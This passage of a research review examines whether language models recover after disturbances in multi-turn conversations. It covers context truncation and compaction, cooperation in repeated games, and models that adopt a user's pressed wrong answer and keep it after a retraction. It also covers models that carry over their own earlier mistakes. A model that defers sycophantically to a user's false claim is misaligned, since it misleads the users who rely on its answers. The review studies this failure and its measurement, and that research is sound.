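The append rows are the best evidence in the paper about missing memory. When 200 tokens stayed in the context, 70% of runs ended somewhere else. When the same amount of text was removed after one step, 36% did, which is the rate expected between two undisturbed runs. The model's response to the removed text stayed in the context but had little or no detectable effect 14 steps later. With 50 runs in each group, the 34-point gap is too large to be chance, but the 14-point gap at 80 tokens could be.

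The dialog results are hard to interpret. Off-topic text of 20 tokens led to 70% switching, and 400 tokens led to 58%. Since the shorter text appeared to have at least as much effect as the longer text, these conversations most likely vary a lot even without off-topic text.

Compaction works like the replace rule. If the summary contains "the capital is Sydney", the model no longer has the exchange in which it first answered "Canberra". If the summary leaves the dispute out, the model will appear to have recovered.

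### Cooperation with 0 to 80 rounds of history

*The Memory Curse* varied the length of the record over a much wider range. Copies of the same model played one of four games for up to 500 rounds, and each prompt listed the players' choices from the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The researchers tested seven open-weight models and ran each combination three times. The models wrote out their reasoning before each choice, and the prompt gave a 99% probability that another round would follow.

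Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the games were:

- a public goods game, in which three players each keep a point or put it into a pool that grows by half and is shared equally
- a trust game, in which two players do well by cooperating but one can gain more by defecting
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim between 2 and 5 points and the lower claim earns a bonus

Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in five of the 28.

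| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2 | 100.0 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 32.8 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
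| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, public goods | 11.2 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 98.0 | 97.9 |

GPT-OSS-20B looks forgiving in the prisoner's dilemma when its prompt includes only the last two rounds, but each betrayal then drops out of the prompt after two rounds. When betrayals stay in the prompt for 80 rounds, the model cooperates only about a fifth of the time.

The same pattern appears within a single trust game when the players have unequal memories. One player saw a record of two rounds, and its partner, running on the same model, saw 80. In all five models tested, the player with the shorter record cooperated more, even though both had played the same rounds and it faced the less cooperative partner. For Llama-4-Scout, the cooperation rate was 32.3% with the shorter record and 4.2% with the longer one.

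A researcher who accidentally drops the history could report either a recovery or a collapse of trust, depending on the experiment. With no history, the agents in the experiment by Hishiki and colleagues mostly cooperated, whereas most models in the trust game cooperated less than 6% of the time.

The other 10 combinations all stayed above 95% cooperation with records of 20 rounds or more. The researchers say these combinations kept at least 95% cooperation at every history length, but their results don't quite support this. Nine of the 10 fell below 95% with no history, Qwen dropped to between 90% and 94% in the trust game with records of three to 10 rounds, and Llama-4-Scout cooperated 0.4% of the time in the traveler's dilemma with a record of one round.

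This group is better evidence of resilience than forgiveness under a short record is, because any betrayal in the last 80 rounds was still in the prompt when the model chose to cooperate. But a model can only show resilience if there has been a betrayal, and in seven of the 10 combinations cooperation was at least 99.8% at every record length from one round up, so the players had almost nothing to forgive.

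Qwen's play in the public goods game is more informative. At round 81, it wrote in its reasoning that one or two players had sometimes deviated, then argued for continuing to cooperate. Since the defections were in view and its cooperation rate stayed near 98%, this looks like real recovery, at least from occasional lapses. A scripted partner that defected for several rounds in a row would be a harder test.

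*The Memory Curse* reports average cooperation over whole games, so it doesn't directly test how recovery time depends on the length of the memory window. A researcher could test this with the game records by finding each defection that followed a run of mutual cooperation and counting the rounds until both players cooperated again. If recovery took about two rounds with a two-round window and about 20 with a 20-round window, truncation would be the likely cause of the recovery.

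Written reasoning also affected the result. At 80 rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time in the trust game when it reasoned first and 100% when it gave only its choice. The prompt included the long record both times, so more history doesn't automatically reduce cooperation.

The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. At 80 rounds, its cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, which was not in the training data. They chose the examples for their reasoning, not the final choice, but 98% ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to think about the future, or just to cooperate whatever happens. Distinguishing between these would require testing it with a partner that keeps defecting.

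### Rewriting the record at a fixed length

A longer record contains more betrayals, but it also makes the prompt longer, and length alone can affect a model's behavior. To separate these effects in the trust game, the researchers kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced most of it with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. In the most extreme version, only the last two rounds were real.

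The next table compares those results with the ordinary ones for 80 and for two rounds of real history. All figures are percentages of cooperative choices.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds | 2 real and 78 invented rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 50.8 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.2 | 45.0 | 87.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 51.2 | 84.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 37.8 | 45.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 28.7 | 36.3 |

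Cooperation rose in every model even though the record was as long as before, so the record's length can't have caused the earlier drop. The effect faded as the researchers restored more of the real record. With 40 real rounds, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation was down to 11.6%.

The invented rounds hid the betrayals and also gave false evidence that the partner was trustworthy. For Llama-3.3-70B, cutting the record to two real rounds raised cooperation by 44 percentage points, and adding 78 rounds of invented cooperation raised it by another 47, so about half of the improvement came from the false evidence. Measuring only the effect of the betrayals would require filler that contains no information about the partner.

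A variation in the traveler's dilemma used an invented record that mixed full cooperation with full defection. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after the all-cooperative record and 3.1% after the mixed one, while Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time after both. Because the mixed record showed defections, this is a fairly direct test of resilience, and Llama-3.3-70B was resilient in this game. However, it cooperated 6.9% of the time in the trust game with a real record, so its resilience did not hold across games.

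### When a longer window makes no difference

The window test assumes that only the history carries information from one turn to the next. *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) shows how the test can go wrong when information also travels by a second route. Two agents running on gpt-5.4-mini had to invent a code. In each of 200 rounds, a sender saw four objects and sent a short string of letters to tell a receiver which one was the target. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

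Both agents saw a limited number of recent rounds. In one version, each also had a private notepad of up to 150 words, which it rewrote every round and could read in the next. The table shows accuracy over the last 50 rounds.

| Possible messages | Memory | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Recent rounds only | 50% | 34% | 52% | 52% |
| 25 | Recent rounds only | 46% | | 80% | 70% |
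| 25 | Recent rounds and notepad | 64% | | 88% | 80% |

Lengthening the window helped, up to 20 rounds, when there were 25 possible messages. It didn't help when there were 64, but agents with a notepad reached 94% in that setting with only the 10 most recent rounds.

These results come from a single run of each setting. When Talebirad and colleagues ran the 64-message game three times with a 20-round window, accuracy averaged 76% with the notepad and 58% without it, so the 94% probably came from a lucky run. Also, nobody disturbed the agents during the game. It tests whether they can build up a shared code, which is a different skill from recovering.

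A notepad that the model can write to limits what a researcher can conclude from window length. Suppose a user claims that Australia's capital is Sydney, and the model writes "capital is Sydney" in its notepad after turn 2. Its wrong answers will continue whatever the window length. If it instead writes "user was wrong about Sydney", it may recover at the same turn with every window, and the researchers may credit the model with a recovery that depends on the note. To check for this, they would have to save the notepad at each turn and repeat the test with it removed.

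A flat result can also mean that the model has the information but doesn't use it. Going from 20 rounds to 40 gave the agents twice as many examples of their own code but did not improve their accuracy. A disturbance that is in the context but has no effect because the model makes poor use of distant text meets the definition of recovery, but the same model would probably also miss a correction or an instruction at that distance.

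### Finding out what the model received

Researchers may not know that their experiment limits how much of the conversation the model receives. Programs that run open models locally often have a default context length far below what the model can handle, because long contexts use a lot of memory. A limit of 4,096 tokens would hold only eight of the 500-token turns above. When a conversation exceeds the limit, some programs drop the oldest messages and continue, while others stop with an error. On hosted services, OpenAI's automatic truncation and Anthropic's context editing can both leave the researcher's transcript longer than the text the model received.

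Logging the total input tokens of every call catches most of these problems. Some providers list cached tokens separately, and the total has to include them. With turns of about 500 tokens, the log should follow one of these patterns:

| Total input over the conversation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Rises by about 500 every turn | The full history is there |
| Rises, then levels off near 8,000 | The program drops the oldest turns |
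| Rises, drops sharply, then rises again | Compaction, or a cleared history |
| Flat from the first turns | No history, or a very short window |

Input length can also stay flat by design. In the signalling game, the sender's input stayed near 780 tokens from round 25 to round 200, as expected when it includes only a fixed number of recent rounds.

Moving the disturbance to a different turn helps distinguish compaction from rolling truncation. With an 8,000-token limit, a rolling window drops a disturbance from turn 2 at turn 18 and one from turn 12 at turn 28. Compaction at the same limit replaces either one with a summary at about turn 17. If the model recovers at the same turn wherever the disturbance was, researchers should look for a summary.

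Token counts don't show which text is missing. Researchers who run the model themselves can save the exact tokens it receives, after the software has added its markers and made any cuts. Those using a hosted model can save the request and any edits or summaries the provider returns, and switch off automatic truncation so that an overlong conversation returns an error.

When researchers can't read the provider's summary, they can again fork the conversation and ask for another detail from the user's message that contained the claim about Sydney, such as the name of a made-up hotel, the Varnel. If no later turn repeated the name, a correct answer shows that something from that message survived. The claim about Sydney may still be lost, since a summary could keep the hotel and leave out the argument. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the message was lost, because the model may have the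 text and fail to find it.

With these records, researchers can label each scored turn by whether the disturbance was present word for word, only in a summary or note, or not at all. In the example with an 8,000-token window, a 30-turn conversation has 28 turns after the disturbance. The disturbance is still present in 15 of them and gone from the other 13, so averaging all 28 would mix evidence about recovery with evidence about missing memory.

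## Do models recover while the earlier turns stay in view?

In the most thorough study of recovery so far, Shnaidman tried nine ways of repairing the same conversations, five of which kept the full history, and compared each result with an undisturbed version. Most models did not return to baseline while the turns applying pressure stayed in the history, although some came much closer than the headline counts suggest.

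### A user who insists, then backs down

Shnaidman took 500 questions from each of two standard question sets. TruthfulQA-MC covers common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro has harder exam-style questions in many subjects. Before testing any model, Shnaidman picked one wrong answer per question at random. The seven models came from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, had 1.5 to 14 billion weights, and were released in 2024 or earlier.

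In each disturbed conversation, the user argues for the chosen wrong answer three times, first saying it "might be" right, then being "pretty sure", and finally calling it "definitely" correct. The model answers each time. The user then suggests ignoring the earlier preference and asks again, and a final repair message follows. In the clean conversation, the model gets only the question.

For the final score, the program read the probability the model gave to each option letter as its next token, then scaled these to add up to 1. Random sampling therefore plays no part in the score. The main measure is the hysteresis gap:

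gap = P(pressed answer after the repair) − P(pressed answer in the clean conversation)

On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the pressed answer a probability of 0.091 in the clean conversation and 0.925 under the strongest pressure. After the reset instruction, the probability was still 0.726, which is 0.634 above the clean conversation when calculated before rounding. The reset instruction removed 0.199 of the 0.834 that the pressure had added, less than a quarter.

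Other models did much better, as this selection from the fourteen pairs of model and benchmark shows.

| Model and benchmark | Clean | Under pressure | After the reset instruction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 0.091 | 0.925 | 0.726 | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.081 | 0.971 | 0.343 | 0.262 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro | 0.084 | 0.957 | 0.356 | 0.272 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.096 | 0.926 | 0.107 | 0.011 |
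| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.126 | 0.852 | 0.068 | −0.058 |
| Gemma-2-9B, TruthfulQA | 0.087 | 0.239 | 0.096 | 0.009 |

The last three rows look like recovery, but the three models behaved differently. The pressure barely moved Gemma, so it had little to recover from. Llama moved a long way, then came back past its baseline. Qwen2.5-7B returned almost exactly to baseline on average, but 10.2% of its answers had changed from right to wrong and 6.8% from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.6%.

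Across all fourteen pairs, the average probability of the pressed answer rose from 0.10 to 0.85 under pressure and fell to 0.40 after the reset instruction. The instruction removed about three fifths of the effect.

### Which repairs worked

Shnaidman counted a pair as restored only if it passed five checks. The gap had to be within 0.025 of zero, accuracy could be no more than one percentage point below the clean result, and the probability of the correct answer could be no more than 0.025 lower. The other two checks required the model to be about as certain as before.

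| Repair | What the model still receives | Pairs restored |
|---|---|---|
| Reset instruction | Full history | 2 of 14 |
| User says the claim was wrong | Full history | 2 of 14 |
| System message warns about user claims | Full history | 2 of 14 |
| Model checks the facts before answering | Full history | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary | A summary that names no answer | 11 of 14 |
| Reconstruction | The question and a note excluding user claims | 12 of 14 |
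| Truncation | The question and the reset instruction | 14 of 14 |
| Deletion | The question | 14 of 14 |

System messages hold a developer's instructions and normally carry more weight than user messages. They worked no better here, though the Gemma models don't support separate system messages, so Shnaidman put the text in the user's final message for those models.

The perfect score for deletion is a check on the method. In the published templates, the prompt after deletion matches the clean conversation's prompt word for word, so the gap is zero by construction.

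Truncation adds a little information because it keeps the reset instruction. In the five pairs for which Shnaidman reports the figure, the average gap was −0.003, so the wording of the instruction does not push models towards the pressed answer. The instruction's failure in the full conversation must therefore come from the earlier turns.

The summary and the reconstruction also leave out everything the user argued. Their high scores show that replacing the history works, as long as the replacement leaves out the false claim. Shnaidman wrote one fixed summary for all the questions, but a summary generated by a product could repeat the claim.

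### Removing the pressure one turn at a time

To find out how much of the pressure had to be removed, Shnaidman took five pairs with large gaps and deleted the user's messages step by step, starting with the strongest. The final reset instruction stayed the same.

| Pressure left in the context | Average gap |
|---|---|
| All three messages | 0.462 |
| Weak and medium | 0.408 |
| Weak only | 0.278 |
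| None | 0.001 |

The weak message only says that the answer "might be" the wrong one and asks the model to reconsider. It still left 60% of the original gap, even after the user asked the model to ignore it. With five pairs, the estimate is rough (95% interval 0.151 to 0.404) but clearly above zero.

The strongest message was also the most recent, so this test can't separate the effect of strength from that of position. Ordinary truncation would remove the messages in the opposite order, starting with the oldest and ending with the most forceful. The history also contains the replies in which the model gave in, and the design does not separate their effect from that of the user's messages.

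### Length, repetition and option letters

The clean conversation is much shorter than the disturbed one, which would normally make it a poor baseline. Shnaidman therefore ran neutral conversations with as many turns as the disturbed one. Their average gap was −0.007, compared with 0.303 after pressure, so length doesn't explain the result.

In another control, the user argued just as confidently for the correct answer. After the reset instruction, the models gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.755 and the usual wrong answer 0.053, so repeated confidence doesn't push models towards wrong answers in general. But 0.755 is higher than their accuracy in clean conversations, where they got only about half the questions right, so the models seem to have kept following whatever the user had argued for, right or wrong.

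Mentioning the wrong answer without pressure had a smaller effect. A neutral remark that some people bring it up left a gap of 0.165, and a statement that it was unsupported or incorrect still left a gap of 0.072. These versions mention the answer only once, while the pressure repeats it and prompts replies from the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of insisting.

Implausible wrong answers also became more likely. For the third of questions where the pressed answer had been least plausible, its probability averaged 0.0001 in clean conversations and 0.23 after pressure and reset.

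The last control tested whether the model was just repeating a letter. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, Shnaidman shuffled the letters after the pressure, so the pressed answer might move from B to E. On MMLU-Pro, the model chose the old letter 11.8% of the time, close to the 11.1% expected by chance, and chose the pressed answer under its new letter 59.8% of the time, so the effect depends mostly on the answer's content. The letter probably contributes something too, because the model chose the pressed answer 79% of the time when the options kept their original letters.

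### When the prompt supplies the answer

The ninth repair kept the whole history and added a block labelled "Trusted evidence". Average accuracy was 0.929, compared with 0.368 under the reset instruction, and the model followed the pressed answer on 4.3% of questions, compared with 41.2%.

Shnaidman built the evidence from the benchmarks' answer keys, and says so. The effect is clearest on MMLU-Pro, where the models averaged about 37% in clean conversations and 90% with the evidence. Recovery alone would have returned them to about 37%, so the extra 53 points came from reading the answer in the prompt. The result does show that the pressure didn't stop the models from using a correct source placed next to the question.

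Evidence from a real search is less reliable. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied wrong answers that models gave without pressure and repeated when asked again. Across four models, retrieved sentences corrected 67% to 76% of these errors when they contained the correct answer, and at most 16% when they didn't. In the worst case, sentences without the correct answer turned 70% of previously correct answers wrong. Good evidence can outweigh a user's false claim, but a search that returns the wrong passage may do more harm than the claim did.

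Tran also found that resetting the context with a fresh chat repaired none of 81 persistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B. The errors were part of the model's baseline, so removing the history could not help.

A counting experiment gives another example of a correction that supplies most of the answer. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a ledger, one record per message, and number each reply. Without any edits, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then edited one saved reply in each of 20 runs, around step 100, to make its number 10 too high. All 20 runs continued from the wrong number and were still 10 too high when Serval scored them 16 to 20 steps later.

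Serval repeated the 20 runs with a reminder of the last correct count before every later message. All 20 returned to the right number, after a median of one step and at most two. The model only had to add one to the figure in the reminder, which came from a program that tracked the true count. So the runs show that the model uses a correct value when it gets one, but not that it can find the error on its own.

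A single reminder was much less dependable. In a harder version, irrelevant text before every message caused counting errors, and Serval gave one reminder after the first error. Fifteen runs had an error early enough to receive it:

- Five never returned to the correct count.
- Four returned and stayed correct to the end.
- Four were correct for at least five steps and then went wrong again.
- One was correct only briefly, and one ended too soon to judge.

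The relapses may be new errors, because the irrelevant text kept appearing. Either way, a study that checked only the next reply or two would have overcounted lasting recoveries.

### Asking the model to think again

Newer models can change their answers sharply after a brief request. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, on six business scenarios. Each scenario described a correlation that didn't establish a cause, such as lower labour costs at firms that use AI. When the prompt asked for an academic analysis, 92% to 100% of replies named a specific problem with inferring a cause, such as another difference between the firms, but only 7% to 18% did when it asked for management advice.

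Okumura then continued the advice conversations with one more message: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." Among the replies that had lacked caution, the share that now showed it was:

| Model | Replies that regained caution |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 52 of 52 (100%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 of 50 (98.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45 of 49 (91.8%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 56 (71.4%) |

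Regression to the mean can't explain much of this. In five of the six scenarios, only one of 200 first replies showed caution, so asking again would have changed very little.

The new message might explain nearly all of it, though. The academic prompts had also asked for an analysis "from the perspective of causal relationships", so the follow-up effectively gives the model the academic task. Okumura acknowledges that the result mixes the effects of this instruction and the conversation before it. The study lacks a control in which a new session receives the request for advice and the instruction to reconsider in a single message. If caution were just as common there, the earlier exchange would have made no difference.

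The academic condition is a rough baseline. Across all 60 conversations per model, GPT 5.5 showed caution in 100% of replies after reconsidering, the same as in the baseline. Gemini did so in 73%, compared with 92% in the baseline. That gap is probably too large to be chance. It might be carryover from the advice, but differences in the prompts' wording could also explain it.

A model can change its answer without reconsidering it. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, asked ten open-weight models to choose a candidate who had priority, then withdrew the priority so that the highest score decided. The models were correct 93.1% of the time when this made a different candidate the right choice, but only 46.7% of the time when the original candidate also had the highest score and so remained the right choice. Many models apparently took the withdrawal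 as a signal to switch.

In Shnaidman's main test, the user always pressed for a wrong answer, so a model that automatically dropped that answer after a retraction would look better than it should. The accuracy check partly guards against this, because the model also has to choose the right option. A stricter test would include cases where the user argues for the correct answer and then retracts it. Shnaidman's control with pressure toward the correct answer is close to this, but it used the reset instruction, which doesn't tell the model that the claim was false.

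### How close to baseline is close enough?

Shnaidman's five checks are demanding. The neutral summary failed in three pairs and the reconstruction in two, although neither prompt contained any of the user's argument, so those failures must come from the wording of the new prompts. A few of the failures with the full history could have the same cause.

A model can also reasonably end up below its baseline. A user who says "my previous claim was incorrect" gives the model a reason to think the claimed answer is false, and so to rate that answer lower than if nobody had mentioned it. However, the published rule counts a gap of −0.058 as a failure, just as it does a gap of +0.058.

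The reported counts may not follow that rule exactly. Based on the published gaps and accuracies, only Gemma-2-9B on TruthfulQA could have passed all five checks after the reset instruction, but the reported count is two. If gaps below zero were also allowed, Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA would pass too, which would explain the difference.

The reset instruction would still fail for most pairs under a looser standard. Ten of the fourteen pairs had gaps of 0.18 or more, and the loosest tolerance Shnaidman defined was 0.075, so at most four verdicts could change. The strictness matters more for how readers understand the count, because "2 of 14" sounds as if the instruction did almost nothing, when it removed about three fifths of the average effect. Reporting the share of the effect that remains would avoid that impression and would also show that a model with a small gap is very different from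 Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Some researchers might also count it as recovery if the influence of a disturbance fades over later turns. Under the definition used here, a model has recovered if it returns to baseline while the original text is still in the context, whatever the reason. A partial decline is not enough, because it might stop short of baseline. Shnaidman asked the final question immediately after the repair, so we can't tell from the study whether the remaining gap would have shrunk over more turns.

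The limited evidence shows little fading of an earlier turn's influence. In *Dead text or binding clause?*, Zhu (2026) gave models a list of requirements for a program, such as adding an extra empty function, and then withdrew one. With five requirements, Qwen3-8B still followed the withdrawn one in 23% of programs written right after the withdrawal. Adding up to eight unrelated turns before the program made no detectable difference. The model wrote nothing until the final program, so it had no earlier replies to imitate.

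### Do newer models do better?

Shnaidman's models are small and old by late-2026 standards. Size helped up to a point within the Qwen family, where the gap on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.634 with 1.5 billion weights to 0.262 with 7 billion, but was 0.272 with 14 billion. Shnaidman's models also had to answer with a single letter. In Park and colleagues' experiment, letting models write a brief reason first raised accuracy from 46.7% to 74.5% on cases where the answer should stay the same, so current models that reason before replying might recover more often.

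Zhu's results give some reason for optimism. Two models stronger than Qwen3-8B, qwen3-max and kimi-k2.7-code, never followed a withdrawn requirement in about 600 programs each. Qwen3-8B followed it in 1% of its programs when there were two requirements and in 40% when there were eight. But withdrawing a requirement is an unambiguous instruction, and checking for an extra function is simple. A user's false factual claim may be harder to set aside, because the model also has to work out the right answer.

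Stronger models still have trouble with their own earlier answers. In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) showed models a video and gave them one clue per turn about an object or moment in it. They counted how often a model repeated its previous answer after a new clue had ruled it out.

| Model | Repeated the ruled-out answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.7% |
| Grok-4.3 | 20.7% |
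| o3 | 22.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.4% |
| 14 open-weight models | 29% to 65% |

These rates have no matched baseline, so some of the errors might also occur in a model that saw all the clues at once. The rates still suggest that the problem is smaller in stronger models but doesn't disappear. Telling a model to ignore its earlier answers didn't help in the one case that Suresh and colleagues tested, where Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy over 300 conversations went from 58.0% to 54.7%.

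Direct tests on the newest models mostly measure whether they give way in the first place. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) measures how often two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and two Claude 5 models (Sonnet and Opus) adopt a wrong answer that a prompt endorses. *SPINE* (2026) continues a disagreement for up to 25 turns and grades how firmly the model holds its position at each turn. Neither measurement shows what happens after a user gets a model to change its answer and then retracts the claim.

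No published study appears to have tested a frontier model from late 2026 under pressure, after the pressure is withdrawn, and in a matched clean conversation. Companies don't always reveal the probabilities that Shnaidman used, but researchers could run each version several times and count the answers. With 500 questions, a gap of 0.18, the smallest among Shnaidman's ten clear failures, would be easy to detect.

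## How much of the carryover comes from the model's own replies?

The conversations in Shnaidman's experiment contained both the user's false claims and the replies in which the model accepted them. Either could have led the model to repeat the wrong answer. In turn 2 of the Canberra conversation, the user insists that the capital is Sydney and the model agrees. If the model answers "Sydney" again at turn 5, it may still be deferring to the user, or it may only be staying consistent with its own earlier reply.

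In the second case, the model can seem unable to recover even though the user's message no longer has any effect by itself. Each wrong reply also adds another copy of the error to the history, so the carryover could grow after the user has stopped arguing. To separate the effect of the user's messages from that of the model's replies, researchers have to edit one and leave the other unchanged.

### When the model makes the first mistake

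A model can disturb its own conversation by guessing too early. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split each of 600 instructions into pieces. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes.

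Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average when the instruction was split across several messages than when it came in one. Joining the pieces into a single message gave 95.1% of the original performance, so the new wording explains little of the loss. Laban and colleagues conclude that models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover".

The evidence about recovery comes from a smaller test on four of the tasks. After the last piece, the user sent one more message that repeated all the pieces.

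| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One message, original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| One message, pieces joined | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces spread over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Pieces over several turns, then all repeated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the second and fourth rows, the newest message contains everything the model needs. The main difference is what comes before it, and GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when the earlier conversation was included. The true drop may be larger. A conversation in this simulation ends as soon as the model answers correctly, so the repeated message probably gave the model another attempt only in conversations where it had already failed.

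Laban and colleagues attribute the carryover to the models' own replies. The models often proposed full solutions before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions, and later relied on those assumptions. This explanation fits the results, but the history also contained the user's fragments, and the experiment did not edit either part.

These models date from 2025 or earlier. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* repeated the comparison with five models, including newer ones, scored from 0 to 1. Splitting the task lowered scores by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. The loss is smaller in the newer models but still present.

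### Replaying the conversation without the replies

The same study then tested the replies directly. The researchers took finished conversations, replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and left the user's messages unchanged. The model then wrote its final reply again.

Removing the models' replies raised the average score over 2,973 conversations from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041). Splitting the tasks had lowered the five models' scores by about 0.186 on average, so the gain was roughly a seventh of the loss. That is much less than one would expect if the models' own replies caused the whole loss.

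But the average combines large effects in opposite directions. Removing the replies raised the score by 0.223 on tasks that involve calling software functions but lowered it by 0.133 on programming tasks, probably because an earlier draft of a program is useful when writing the next one. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149 across all tasks, while the other four models gained. On tasks with a simple right or wrong result, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Deleting a model's replies can remove useful work as well as mistakes.

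Deleting replies also makes the prompt much shorter. To check whether this mattered, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each placeholder had as many words as the reply it replaced. In 264 conversations chosen for this test, the short placeholders raised the score by 0.069 and the long ones by 0.068, so length doesn't seem to explain the gain. The control is rough because it matched words rather than tokens, and long runs of one repeated word are unusual in a conversation.

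Such a replay shows which part of the history caused the carryover. Even a complete return to baseline would not count as recovery, because a turn includes the model's reply, and replacing the reply removes part of the disturbance.

### Why a rerun can look like recovery

To find out which replies hurt the result, the researchers replaced one reply at a time with "Acknowledged", resent the recorded user messages that followed it, and had the model rewrite all its later replies. They tested 237 conversations in which the model had done badly when given the instruction in pieces but well when given it all at once. In 151 of them (63.7%), at least one edit improved the result.

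That percentage is less impressive than it looks. The researchers tried about six edits per conversation. If editing made no difference and each rerun had a 15% chance of improving the result by luck, the chance of at least one improvement in six would be:

1 − 0.85⁶ ≈ 62%

Selecting failed conversations makes such luck likely, because they have far more room to improve than to get worse. Individually, 31.5% of the edits improved the result, 10.8% made it worse and the rest changed nothing.

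Repeated runs varied by chance even though the researchers set the temperature to 0, which is supposed to make a model choose the most probable token every time. When they took 60 edits with large effects and ran each one twice more, only 43 (71.7%) gave the same kind of result all three times.

The study therefore includes an unedited replay, which works like this:

1. Copy the conversation up to and including the chosen reply.
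2. In one copy, replace that reply with "Acknowledged". In the other, leave it alone.
3. Send both copies the same recorded user messages, and let the model write every later reply afresh.
4. Compare the two new results with each other, and ignore the original one.

For 219 edits in 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, the edited copy scored 0.085 higher on average (95% interval 0.027 to 0.154). Editing a single reply therefore helps by more than luck on average, but it can also do harm: the edited copy did better in 57 cases, worse in 35 and the same in 127.

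Replacing all the replies in the same 40 conversations raised the score by 0.358 over an unedited rerun of the final reply, compared with only 0.027 across all conversations. The gap is mainly due to these 40 having already gone wrong, so their histories contained an unusual number of harmful replies. Comparing against an unedited rerun accounts for luck in the final reply but not for these unusual histories. The 0.358 gain is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much the replies lowered the score in some failed conversations with one model, but a very poor estimate of their effect in general.

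Any experiment that repairs a conversation and runs it again needs this control. Suppose a researcher takes a run of the Canberra conversation that ended with "Sydney", deletes the model's concession, reruns it and gets "Canberra". In the earlier made-up figures, 60% of disturbed runs end with "Canberra", so the researcher would get the same result about 60% of the time without deleting anything.

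The effect of editing a reply had almost no correlation (−0.005) with the number of turns between that reply and the end of the conversation. Truncation, which drops the oldest replies, would therefore often leave the harmful ones in place.

### Do people's real conversations show the same thing?

Splitting an instruction into pieces can encourage a model to guess. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) instead used 350 logged conversations between people and chatbots. Four models answered each later message with the full history and with several reduced versions of it. GPT-5 then judged which answer was better.

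Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary worked about as well as keeping it in full, and sometimes better. Keeping the user's messages but replacing the replies with a placeholder lowered quality modestly, while deleting the whole history lowered it a lot.

In this main test, the earlier replies came from the original logs, so other models had written them. When Huang and colleagues tested each model with its own replies instead, omitting those replies often did no harm. One reason is that 36.4% of the later messages made sense on their own. An earlier reply adds little at such a turn, so a model can do well without it whether or not the model is good at setting its own mistakes aside.

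The researchers also looked for context pollution, their term for a model relying too much on an earlier reply. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used one method, UMAP, and later another, t-SNE. With its UMAP code still in the context, the model carried over a setting from it and introduced a bug. Without the old reply, it wrote correct code. Across 150 conversations, another model flagged 104 of GPT-5.2's 729 replies (14.3%) as polluted in some way.

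Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, from Wikipedia or random programs, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. In the three most common categories, every flagged problem disappeared. They conclude that the content of the replies causes the pollution and that length alone does not.

The conclusion is probably right, but this test was almost certain to support it. The judge looked for errors carried over from earlier replies, but the researchers had replaced those replies with encyclopedia passages. They also retested only flagged cases and did not report rerunning them with the history unchanged. A better test would count bugs in all the new code, whatever their source.

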